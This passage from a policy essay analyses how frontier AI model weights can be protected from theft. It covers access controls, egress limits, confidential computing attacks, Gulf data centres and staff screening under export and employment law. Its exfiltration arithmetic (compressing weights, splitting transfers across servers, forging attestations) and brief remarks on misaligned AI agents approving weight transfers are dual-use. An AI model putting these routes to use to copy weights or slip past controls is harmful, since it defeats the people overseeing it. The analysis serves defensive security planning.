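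But a model's value is concentrated in its weight files. A thief can copy a known set of files with a short command, while stealing records on the 159 million monthly users at stake in the Irish case may require searching several databases and extracting the useful parts. An untrained escort might paste the copy command as readily as any other. An egress limit can block the transfer regardless of what the command is called or who sends it.

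That leaves commands that weaken the block itself. An engineer in another country might send an update that raises the transfer limit or adds a new account, and the theft could follow weeks later. The person who approves changes to these controls has to understand the code and should not report to the engineer who wrote it. Few people need to do this work, so a developer can afford to hire people with the expertise that Microsoft's escorts often lacked.

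## Technical evidence on access controls and physical possession

Much of the technical work on protecting weights builds on a 2024 RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and looked for records of real attacks. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, the great majority of which attackers had already used against other digital systems.

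### Attacks by network, by person and by hand

RAND sorts the 38 methods into nine categories. The last column below is only a rough judgement of what an attacker mainly needs, because a real theft would usually combine several methods.

| Category | Methods | What the attacker mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | A network path |
| Stealing or guessing credentials | 4 | A network path, often with someone to deceive |
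| Breaking the access control system | 4 | A network path |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A network path and a forgotten copy or weak login |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | A network path, sometimes only a customer account |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | Closeness to the machines, or planted equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Presence at a building or device |
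| Supply chain | 3 | A supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A person inside |

On this count, an attacker could try 20 of the 38 methods from any country with an internet connection. Seven need physical presence, ranging from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Five use people, for example through bribery, extortion or getting a candidate hired. These figures count methods, not likely thefts, so they can't show that network attacks cause most of the risk. They show that a rule about either server location or staff would leave many of the methods uncovered.

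RAND also asked experts to rate, from one to five, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The published scores are rounded summaries of their opinions. Experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. Their answers varied much more on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, the threats that matter most for choosing between personnel access and server location, but they broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

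### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to a class of attacker, and each includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, basic limits on access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, with logs of sensitive activity |
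| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 with guarded data centres and encrypted disks and still have little protection against its own administrators.

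RAND's experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists, has drafted a specification for SL5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

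Under the draft, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", which are sealed-off parts of a network with no outside connection. Only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature can run there. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave, so a researcher who wants to study a model's internals has to submit a finished program.

Each enclave must be in a single building. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly, so staff have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. The secure areas have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

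The most demanding standard for weights therefore combines access rules with rules about buildings. The network can extend to an office in another city if that office meets the same physical requirements, but an administrator could not connect from home.

The draft covers development, training and a company's own use of its models. A copy that serves the public over the internet can't run on a network with no outside connections, so it needs other protection. Thiergart and colleagues leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft is based on expert judgement and existing government standards, not on attacks against a finished enclave.

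### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, they included two-person authorisation for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. They did not cover theft by state programmes that target the company specifically. Nor did they cover theft by insiders who already had access to systems that process weights, or could request it, and who could copy the weights most easily.

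Anthropic recommends much stronger security, roughly SL4, for the whole industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or dramatically speed up AI research. It considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. At that threshold, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including a company's chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so it could have a model past either threshold without having promised SL4 protection for it.

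Anthropic's plan includes "moonshot" security research, which the company had launched by April 2026. Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

The first version of the policy went further by committing Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The company now argues that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. This argument is serious when applied to pausing but weaker when applied to security, because guarding weights better helps a developer whatever its rivals do.

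Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its own security levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the April update, describes the new standard for misuse risks as RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. By that description, the standard goes further than ASL-3 on insiders but doesn't aim to stop states. Google DeepMind can accept security below its recommended level, for example if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities.

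The level of security OpenAI requires is less clear. Delaney and colleagues quote its framework as requiring safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. The version OpenAI published in April 2025 lists types of control, such as access management, but does not tie them to a RAND level or specify which attackers it leaves out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds measures to secure weights in the policies of 11 developers, including OpenAI, but including such measures does not make a policy strict.

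Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 risk-management criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores cover far more than weight security, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Stelling and colleagues warned that companies that measure risk against their competitors could lower their standards together. This warning applies directly to Google DeepMind's matching clause. They also cautioned that a framework may not reflect what a company does. Actual security could be better or worse than these documents suggest.

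### Fewer people, two approvals and a slow exit

Narrowing access, requiring two people and limiting outgoing data each protect against failures of the others. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how the first two combine.

Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of everyone else. If 200 people can each copy the file alone, the chance that at least one will try is about 18%. With 20 people it falls to 2%.

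Now suppose copying the weights requires two people. Among 200 people, the chance of having at least two would-be thieves is about 1.7%, and among 20 it is about 0.02%. Requiring two-person authorisation for a large group therefore reduces the risk about as much as cutting the group to a tenth of its size, and doing both reduces it far more.

Careless approval is probably a greater weakness than collusion. If colleagues approve one request in ten without reading it, the risk that a lone thief in the group of 20 succeeds is about 0.2% a year, ten times the risk from two thieves working together. The two-thief estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each employee's chance of becoming a thief is independent, and an intelligence service that recruits one employee may go on to recruit a second. A company gains more from making approvals rare and easy to check than from adding a third signature.

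RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some said weights could not be secure unless developers cut that number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Much of the conflict disappears if most researchers use a copy-resistant interface, because the limit then needs to apply only to the people who can change that interface.

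Neither measure helps if a hacker takes control of the software that checks the approvals. An egress limit built into separate hardware can still slow the theft, because nobody can change it by sending a command. This is why Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to be a hard cap.

Software accounts and AI agents need the same limits, since nationality rules can't apply to them. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third most important of all the field's priorities. Agents also complicate two-person authorisation. If one copy of a model asks to move the weights and another approves, both may have the same flaw or fall for the same trick, so the company should still require a person to approve.

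### How long a copy takes

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them out in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a fast but ordinary speed for a data centre connection. If outbound transfers were limited to one megabyte a second, copying would take about 11.6 days, which gives a security team time to notice. The limit accounts for the entire difference, since the thief, the account and the building can be the same in both cases.

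A thief would first try to shrink the file. Storing each weight in four bits, as in the Mistral leak, halves the terabyte. Davis Brown, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported compressing weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss. They found that thieves could compress this heavily because they don't need to run the model straight away and can accept slow, compute-intensive decompression later. A trillion weights at two bytes each would then take up between 20 and 125 gigabytes.

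| Size of the copy | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days |
| 125 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| 20 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours |

Raising the transfer limit matters just as much. An administrator who raises it from one megabyte a second to 100 cuts the time to transfer the full file from 11.6 days to under three hours. A thief who can both raise the limit and compress the file needs only minutes.

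The times in the table are calculated, and the compression ratios come from experiments. How low a company can set the output limit in practice is a matter of judgement, and RAND's experts debated it heatedly. Some called output limits incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and could not work without severely harming legitimate work.

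Limiting the data that servers can send out can slow the theft of model weights, but how much it helps depends on how much output the model has to produce. A server that produces 10,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, sends 40 kilobytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte would take 289 days to leave. But a popular service needs many servers, and an attacker who controls 1,000 of them could send a different piece from each and finish in about seven hours. The limit therefore has to apply to all the servers together. Even then, if a million people are reading answers at 50 tokens a second, the service has to send 200 megabytes a second, enough to move a terabyte in 83 minutes.

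A low limit is much more realistic for an enclave that serves only a company's researchers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave, to save bandwidth. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Training across several sites breaks that condition because the sites must keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. The draft would therefore require developers to carry the updates on disks, and it acknowledges that such training may not be feasible.

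Strong compression makes it harder for anyone to rely on an egress limit to keep model weights from being stolen. To keep a 20-gigabyte compressed copy from leaving within six months, the limit would have to be about 1.3 kilobytes a second, which is only enough to supply text to around six readers. An egress limit is better seen as a way to slow a theft until someone notices it than as a way to prevent it. It also doesn't protect the techniques behind a model, which can leak in a conversation.

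Anyone who can plug a memory card into the right machine and walk out with it can bypass a limit on the network. A card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The case for controlling location begins with the people who have physical access to the machines.

### What confidential computing is supposed to do

Disk encryption stops protecting weights once the server decrypts them to run the model, because anyone who controls the server can ordinarily read them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with protections built into the chips.

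Confidential computing relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts inside each processor. When the server starts, the processor checks which software is running and signs a statement about it, called an attestation. The developer, who may be on another continent, verifies the signature and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the chip is genuine and the software is approved. The processor then decrypts the weights inside a protected area and encrypts whatever it writes to ordinary memory, so the owner of the building should see only scrambled data.

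If confidential computing worked against every attacker, the server's location and who maintained it would matter little. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next strategic step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In 2026, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted still ranked its implementation fourth in importance.

### Attacks by people who hold the machine

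In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on this kind of protection. They attached equipment costing under $1,000 to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors by observing the encrypted traffic. Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier and worked on servers with an older type of memory.

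The most serious consequence is that someone with a processor's secret signing key can forge a valid attestation for a machine that has no protection, and the developer's own system may then send that machine the key to the weights. TEE.fail showed that an attacker could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. This fits the warning from Thiergart and colleagues that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor. Weights in the AI chip's own memory are harder to tap because that memory is inside the same package as the chip, but an attacker who can forge the attestation may not need to tap it.

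The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server and control of its basic software. A remote hacker lacks physical access, and a cleaner with a key to the building lacks control of the software. The company that owns and runs the data centre has both, and a government that can give it orders might too.

AMD and Intel replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it had no plans to release a fix. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. These responses are fair, since the products protect mainly against malicious software and dishonest remote administrators. But the customer still has to trust whoever controls the building, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

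The experiments show that a university team can defeat the protection on real processors with cheap equipment. Nobody has publicly extracted a frontier model's weights from a working cluster this way. How much harder that would be is uncertain, but a state with physical possession would have far more money and time than the researchers did. Scher and Thiergart had already warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

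On current evidence, access controls cannot replace a secure location when a hostile host physically controls the servers. The case for relying on access controls is much stronger against a remote administrator, because confidential computing can keep the administrator from reading the weights without depending on where the servers are.

### Tampering, seizure and orders to hand over keys

An attacker may also change the hardware before it reaches the data centre. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed staff of the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing implants. The equipment looked normal when it arrived. A developer can inspect a sample of its chips, but this is unlikely to find every implant. Keeping the data centre in Virginia doesn't protect against parts altered in a foreign factory.

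A host government that openly seizes a data centre may struggle to get the weights. If its soldiers cut the power, ordinary working memory soon loses its contents, and the disks hold only encrypted files. The developer can refuse to resend the decryption key when the machines restart. To get a usable copy, the government would have to keep the machines running and attack them quickly, or find the key stored on site.

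Secret access is the greater danger because a government could place a technician in the data centre and spend months attaching and testing equipment while the developer sees normal attestations. RAND warned that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state trying to steal weights covertly. It added that protecting weights would be much harder in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for domestic cyber or physical operations.

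A government can also demand the encryption keys by law. In 2018 Apple began storing the keys for Chinese users' iCloud accounts in China, where the law required it to keep the data. Even hardware that works perfectly offers no protection if the developer or its local partner has to hand over the keys. Keeping the keys in another country helps, but the government can then threaten to close the business.

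### Frontier data centres in the Gulf

These risks became practical in May 2025, when the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others joined a one-gigawatt project there called Stargate UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on conditions that included security and reporting requirements.

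Supporters argued that the Gulf states would buy Chinese equipment if the United States refused. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also said smuggling was easier to prevent than critics believed, because the chips come in racks that weigh about two tons and an inspector can count them. Critics pointed to G42's earlier dealings with Chinese companies and worried that chips, or remote access to them, would end up helping China.

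Most of the argument was about chips. Counting racks is a good way to detect missing chips but not stolen weights, because a thief can copy the weights and leave every rack in place. If an American developer runs its best model in Abu Dhabi to serve nearby customers, the weights have to be there too, and someone in the building will have physical access to the machines.

The UAE has shown that it can acquire serious hacking skills. In 2021, three former members of the US intelligence community or military agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US charges over hacking services they had provided through an Emirati company. Two were US citizens, who would have passed a nationality check, and the third was a former US citizen. The case doesn't show that the UAE would steal weights from a partner, and the country has strong reasons not to. It depends on American chips and has invested heavily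 in American AI companies, and a theft, if discovered, would put both at risk.

Those incentives are real but can weaken. A future government may care less about the relationship, or think it can copy the weights without detection. An intelligence service from a third country might also recruit people at the site without the host's knowledge. A developer can limit the loss by running only older or weaker models in the Gulf and keeping its newest weights at sites where it trusts both the operator and the government. This location-based rule is sensible as long as hardware can't protect weights from people who physically possess it.

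Technology could help a government check where chips are without sending inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by replying quickly to servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds can't have come from more than 300 kilometres away. This could distinguish Abu Dhabi from Shanghai, but it relies on a secret key in each chip. The hardware must therefore resist physical attack, because a thief who extracts the key can let another device in Abu Dhabi answer for a chip that has gone elsewhere.

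### Hardware modules for weights

Banks already use hardware security modules, which are meant to stay secure even when an attacker has physical possession of them. These modules store cryptographic keys and use them in calculations but never release them, and many erase their contents if they detect someone opening the case. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI. Such a device would hold the model weights, accept questions and return only answers, with no command that lets its owner export the weights.

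A module that erases its contents when someone tampers with it is much harder to build for a frontier model than for a bank. A bank's module protects a small number of cryptographic keys and uses little power, while a module for weights has to hold hundreds of gigabytes or more and work at high speed. A rack of the newest AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, so cables and cooling pipes have to pass through the protective case, and each opening is a possible point of attack. Technicians also need to replace faulty parts without triggering the erasure or learning how to avoid it.

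Scher and Thiergart discuss a smaller step, in which a secure processor supervises an ordinary AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Thiergart and colleagues want future AI chips to protect every place where weights exist unencrypted, and to erase sensitive data if someone tampers with them. They warn that developers have to raise these requirements while manufacturers are still designing the chips, because nobody can add them to the silicon afterwards.

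The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, which is a reason for caution about their recommendations in general, but the experts set this ranking. The ranking is not evidence that such a module would work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5. That programme could pay for the missing test of a working module, in which specialist teams would have full possession of it and several months to try to extract the weights.

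## Screening staff: proposals, employment law and workforce data

However good the hardware around the weights is, a few people still have to set the egress limit, approve software changes and look after the keys. Proposals for how a developer should decide whom to trust with this work range from barring foreigners to relying on ordinary hiring checks.

### Four proposals

The bluntest proposal is to bar foreign nationals or require a licence for each one, as the June 2026 directive briefly did for two models. The best argument for it is that foreign governments can coerce even loyal employees. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and police in Wuhan can visit the parents of an engineer who has spent ten years in California. Employers can't measure that pressure, so the proposal relies on nationality, which they can check. However,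 the rule stops applying once the engineer becomes a US citizen, even though the parents still live in Wuhan.

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel argued in Just Security that AI companies should adopt technology control plans, with stricter vetting for people who have more dangerous access, so that the heaviest checks fall on few people. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. But the company writes the plan and mostly checks its own compliance, so a careless company could write a good plan and ignore it.

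A third proposal is for the government to help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the directive, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, or by early October, and lists help with personnel vetting as one possibility. Intelligence agencies know far more than employers do about which recruiters and front companies work for a foreign state.

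The memorandum does not specify which staff the government would vet, by what standard, or how a rejected employee could appeal. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A developer in a dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was, may not want officials advising it on whom to trust. Government vetting can also fail, as it did when Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

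The last option is no screening beyond ordinary hiring. The best argument for it is that limits on permissions protect against every employee, while even a good screen mostly flags innocent people. This is a strong argument against screening a whole company, but a weaker one against screening the people who administer the permissions. Some cheap checks also catch problems that limits on permissions don't, such as an applicant using a stolen identity.

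### A control plan, tier by tier

BIS looks for six elements in a technology control plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel divide personnel screening into three tiers.

Most staff are in the first tier, including people who sell the product, handle contracts or write ordinary code. The company checks their immigration status and compares their names with government blacklists. These checks are enough if its systems actually prevent them from accessing the weights and unreleased models.

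The second tier is for people who query unreleased models or test how much help they give with weapons and hacking. These people pose a risk because of the answers they can get. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the Law Reform Institute asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. The institute, working with an arms-export specialist, judged that each model produced information that arms-export law would probably control in at least one category of military equipment. It did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate. An unreleased model with fewer safeguards would probably reveal more.

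The company reviews these employees' foreign ties and logs both their questions and the model's answers. It needs both because a model can write controlled information on demand, so a record that someone used it reveals little. A factory can rely on a record of who opened which drawing, since the drawings already exist. The full logs of a weapons test would be valuable to a thief, so the company has to guard them too.

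The State Department's policy is to deny arms-export licences for Chinese nationals, and a company can't always know before a test whether it will produce arms data or ordinary dual-use technology. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to exclude some employees from certain weapons-related tests because of their nationality, but not from access to models in general.

The third tier covers the few employees who could move raw weights or disable safeguards. Khawam and Schnabel would screen them using an adapted version of the US government's security clearance guidelines, whose criteria include foreign influence and money troubles. These employees would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the checks would continue after hiring, since an employee can get into debt or fall out with the company years later.

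Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign staff, but the third tier should also cover Americans, who can copy the same files. It should cover contractors too, because outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's login. Tennessee Tech's *Technology Control Plan Template* sensibly has a separate entry for how an organisation screens contractors.

A deemed-export licence adds limited continuing supervision. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the employer normally reports once a year on whether the person's immigration status or job has changed, so the reports would not show that an employee had started copying files. The reports stop if the person gets a green card.

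### "Substantive contacts" instead of nationality

US arms-export rules already contain an alternative to deciding access by nationality. The State Department introduced it in 2011 for foreign organisations that receive American arms technology and employ people from other countries, such as a British manufacturer with an engineer who also holds Iranian citizenship. The employer has to screen these employees, explicitly approve their access, and keep records (Federal Register, 2011).

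The current text, in eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, lets the employer rely on a security clearance from the host government. Otherwise, the employee signs a non-disclosure agreement and the employer screens for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including China and Iran. Such contacts include traveling regularly to a restricted country, keeping a home there, receiving a salary from it, maintaining business relationships there, and having continuing contact with its agents or nationals. Nationality does not by itself prohibit access.

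The State Department's guidance, *Implementation Considerations* (2011), tells employers to judge the nature of each contact, since a foreign trip may be innocuous or a cover for passing on technology. Employers should consider a relative's work as well as the family tie. Past employment by the government of an embargoed country would generally rule a person out. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that screening is required only for people who need access to the controlled items and have no clearance.

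This test can distinguish between people whom a nationality rule treats alike. An Iranian citizen with no remaining ties to Iran could pass, and an American with a consulting contract in Shenzhen might fail if an AI company applied the same questions to all its staff.

But the employer has to presume a risk of diversion when someone has substantive contacts with people from China or certain other countries. A recent graduate from Beijing who calls home every week may therefore be treated little better than under a nationality rule. The department calls the test "a discretionary standard", so two employers could reach opposite decisions about the same person. The test also relies heavily on honest answers. A trained spy would lie, including on the last of the 17 questions in the sample questionnaire, which asks whether the employee answered the others honestly.

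The exemption still depends on location, because the whole transfer must take place inside the country where the recipient is located or operates. It would not cover an administrator who logs in from elsewhere. It also does not cover an American company releasing technology to its own staff in the United States, so an AI developer could borrow the questions but would get no legal protection from using them.

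### How many researchers come from abroad

According to CSET's *Voices of Innovation* (2023), 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET combined three lists of the top 100 US-based researchers for 2010 to 2021, ranked by number of AI papers, by citations and by h-index (a measure that combines papers and citations). Removing duplicates left 217 people, of whom 50 came from China and 14 from India. CSET researched their backgrounds using CVs, online profiles and other public sources, and recorded where they worked in September 2022.

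The 70% figure is a poor guide to who can reach frontier weights. About three-quarters of the 217 people had worked mainly at universities, and most were late in their careers or retired. An American with a degree from Oxford could count as foreign-educated. CSET made no claim about immigration status, so the figure doesn't show how many would need a deemed-export licence.

Newer data cover authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared the 2019 and 2022 conferences, using the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) continued the series with a much larger sample of over 10,000 authors.

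| Conference | First degree in China | Working in the United States | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 | 57% | 34% | 41% |

Carnegie's own figures for 2022 differ slightly from these, so small changes mean little. But China still clearly trains more of the field's top researchers than it used to, and keeps more of them.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 27% of researchers at US institutions in 2019 had first degrees from China. The Paulson Institute put the share at 38% by 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie found that the share had risen a further four percentage points by 2025, measured from its own 2022 figure.

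Khawam and Schnabel cite a different 38% figure, which looks unreliable. They credit MacroPolo with finding that 38% of authors at leading conferences in 2024 had studied in China and that 72% of China-educated researchers work in the United States. The same numbers appear on an unsigned page, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, version 3.0, although MacroPolo had announced that it would publish no new work on its archived website. Carnegie found that 69% of researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2025. This figure and the 72% can both be right only if the two samples were very different.

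Sheehan and Zhuang also followed up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still did, and ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which Anthropic later accused of distillation. A bar on Chinese staff might prevent some of that skill transfer, but American institutions would also lose many of the 87 who stayed.

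The closest figure for a frontier company's workforce comes from The Economist, which found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The 483 included marketing and design staff, and some of the people with Chinese degrees may be US citizens.

### Legal limits on screening

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bans employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire US citizens, recent permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Most visa holders do not have this protection. Employers never need a deemed-export licence for anyone in the protected group or for other permanent residents.

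Employers risk penalties when they read "US person" in the export rules as "US citizen". In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after limiting a document-review project to US citizens because it misunderstood the arms-export rules. Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 over job advertisements with unlawful citizenship requirements.

General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 because it had combined its export checks with the check on whether new staff could legally work in the United States, and had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport. Buchalter (2026), a law firm, advises technology employers to have immigration lawyers and export specialists work together before new staff start. This can prevent unlicensed releases, but the General Motors case shows that employers should keep the documents for export checks separate from those for work authorization.

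The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to hire them, partly by wrongly citing export law. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so the case did not settle how far an employer can rely on export rules in hiring.

Another federal law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, bans national-origin discrimination in hiring, assignments and promotions, and it also protects visa holders. Both laws have exceptions for certain legal or security requirements, but a company's own caution does not qualify. Closed weights are not currently on the export control list, so a developer that kept every Chinese-born engineer away from them would have trouble justifying this under export law. Screening everyone who can move weights, whatever their background, is legally safer and covers more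 of the threat.

Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life ordinarily has to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. In testimony cited by Khawam and Schnabel, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves.

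Showing a spy a screening report could reveal what investigators know, but an innocent person may need to see it to point out that the investigator confused two people with the same name. The law has an exception for investigations of suspected wrongdoing, which helps once a company has evidence against someone but does not cover routine vetting.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access, or that Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of jobs. Either change should include an appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

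### Nationality, money and grievance

Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, examined publicly known cases from 1947 to 2007. Those who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier offenders to be naturalised citizens, to have foreign ties and to act from divided loyalties. About two-thirds volunteered, and 80% received no payment.

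This is some evidence for looking at foreign ties, but little for a nationality test. Everyone in the study was an American citizen, so the deemed-export rule would not have applied to any of them. The study also covers only known spies, so it does not show how many honest employees had similar ties.

In Project Slammer, US intelligence agencies interviewed about 30 imprisoned spies during the 1980s and 1990s. The interviews pointed to a mix of personality problems, grievances and personal crises. Most of the spies had not taken their jobs in order to spy, and a check at hiring would miss someone who turns against the employer five years later. Debt and resentment are also common among people who never steal anything, so neither is enough to identify a spy.

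Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which studies insider threats, found in its research on commercial theft that many employees who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within about a month of leaving. Linwei Ding's last downloads at Google fit this pattern, as do the allegations against Xuechen Li at xAI. Companies can respond to this pattern without background checks, for example by removing access to weights as soon as somebody resigns. But this is too late if the employee copies the files before giving notice.

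Prosecutions are an even less reliable guide to which nationalities pose a risk. A 2018 study of Economic Espionage Act cases by the lawyer Andrew Kim found that 52% of the defendants charged from 2009 to 2015 had Chinese names, up from 17% in earlier years. About a fifth of the defendants with Chinese names were never proven guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for those with Western names. This suggests that the authorities have been too quick to suspect people of Chinese origin, though it doesn't show that Chinese espionage is rare.

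That suspicion does harm even when nobody is charged. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Employees who expect to be profiled may be slower to report an approach from a foreign agent, and such a report could help the company more than the screening does.

### One spy among 1,000 employees

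Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and uses a screen that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. On average, the screen flags 0.8 spies and about 50 honest employees, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags are spies. The spy also has a one in five chance of passing.

The US National Research Council made a similar calculation about polygraphs in 2003. It imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 honest people.

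A second screen helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If it were equally accurate, the number of honest people flagged would fall from 50 with one screen to about 2.5 with both, and about a fifth of the people flagged by both would be guilty. But the chance of catching the spy would fall from 80% to 64%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because both screens might flag the same honest people for their family ties.

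Nationality does much worse as a screen, even if foreign nationals are riskier. If they make up 300 of the 1,000 employees, and each is three times as likely as an American colleague to be the spy, the chance that the spy is foreign is about 56%. Excluding all 300 would remove at least 299 honest people and still miss the spy 44% of the time.

Screening only the 20 people who can move weights would wrongly flag about one person instead of 50. If the spy is equally likely to be anyone in the company, a flag is still more than 98% likely to be wrong. But if a foreign service has placed the spy among those 20, nearly half of the flags would be correct. The case for screening this group therefore depends partly on how well spies can get into those jobs.

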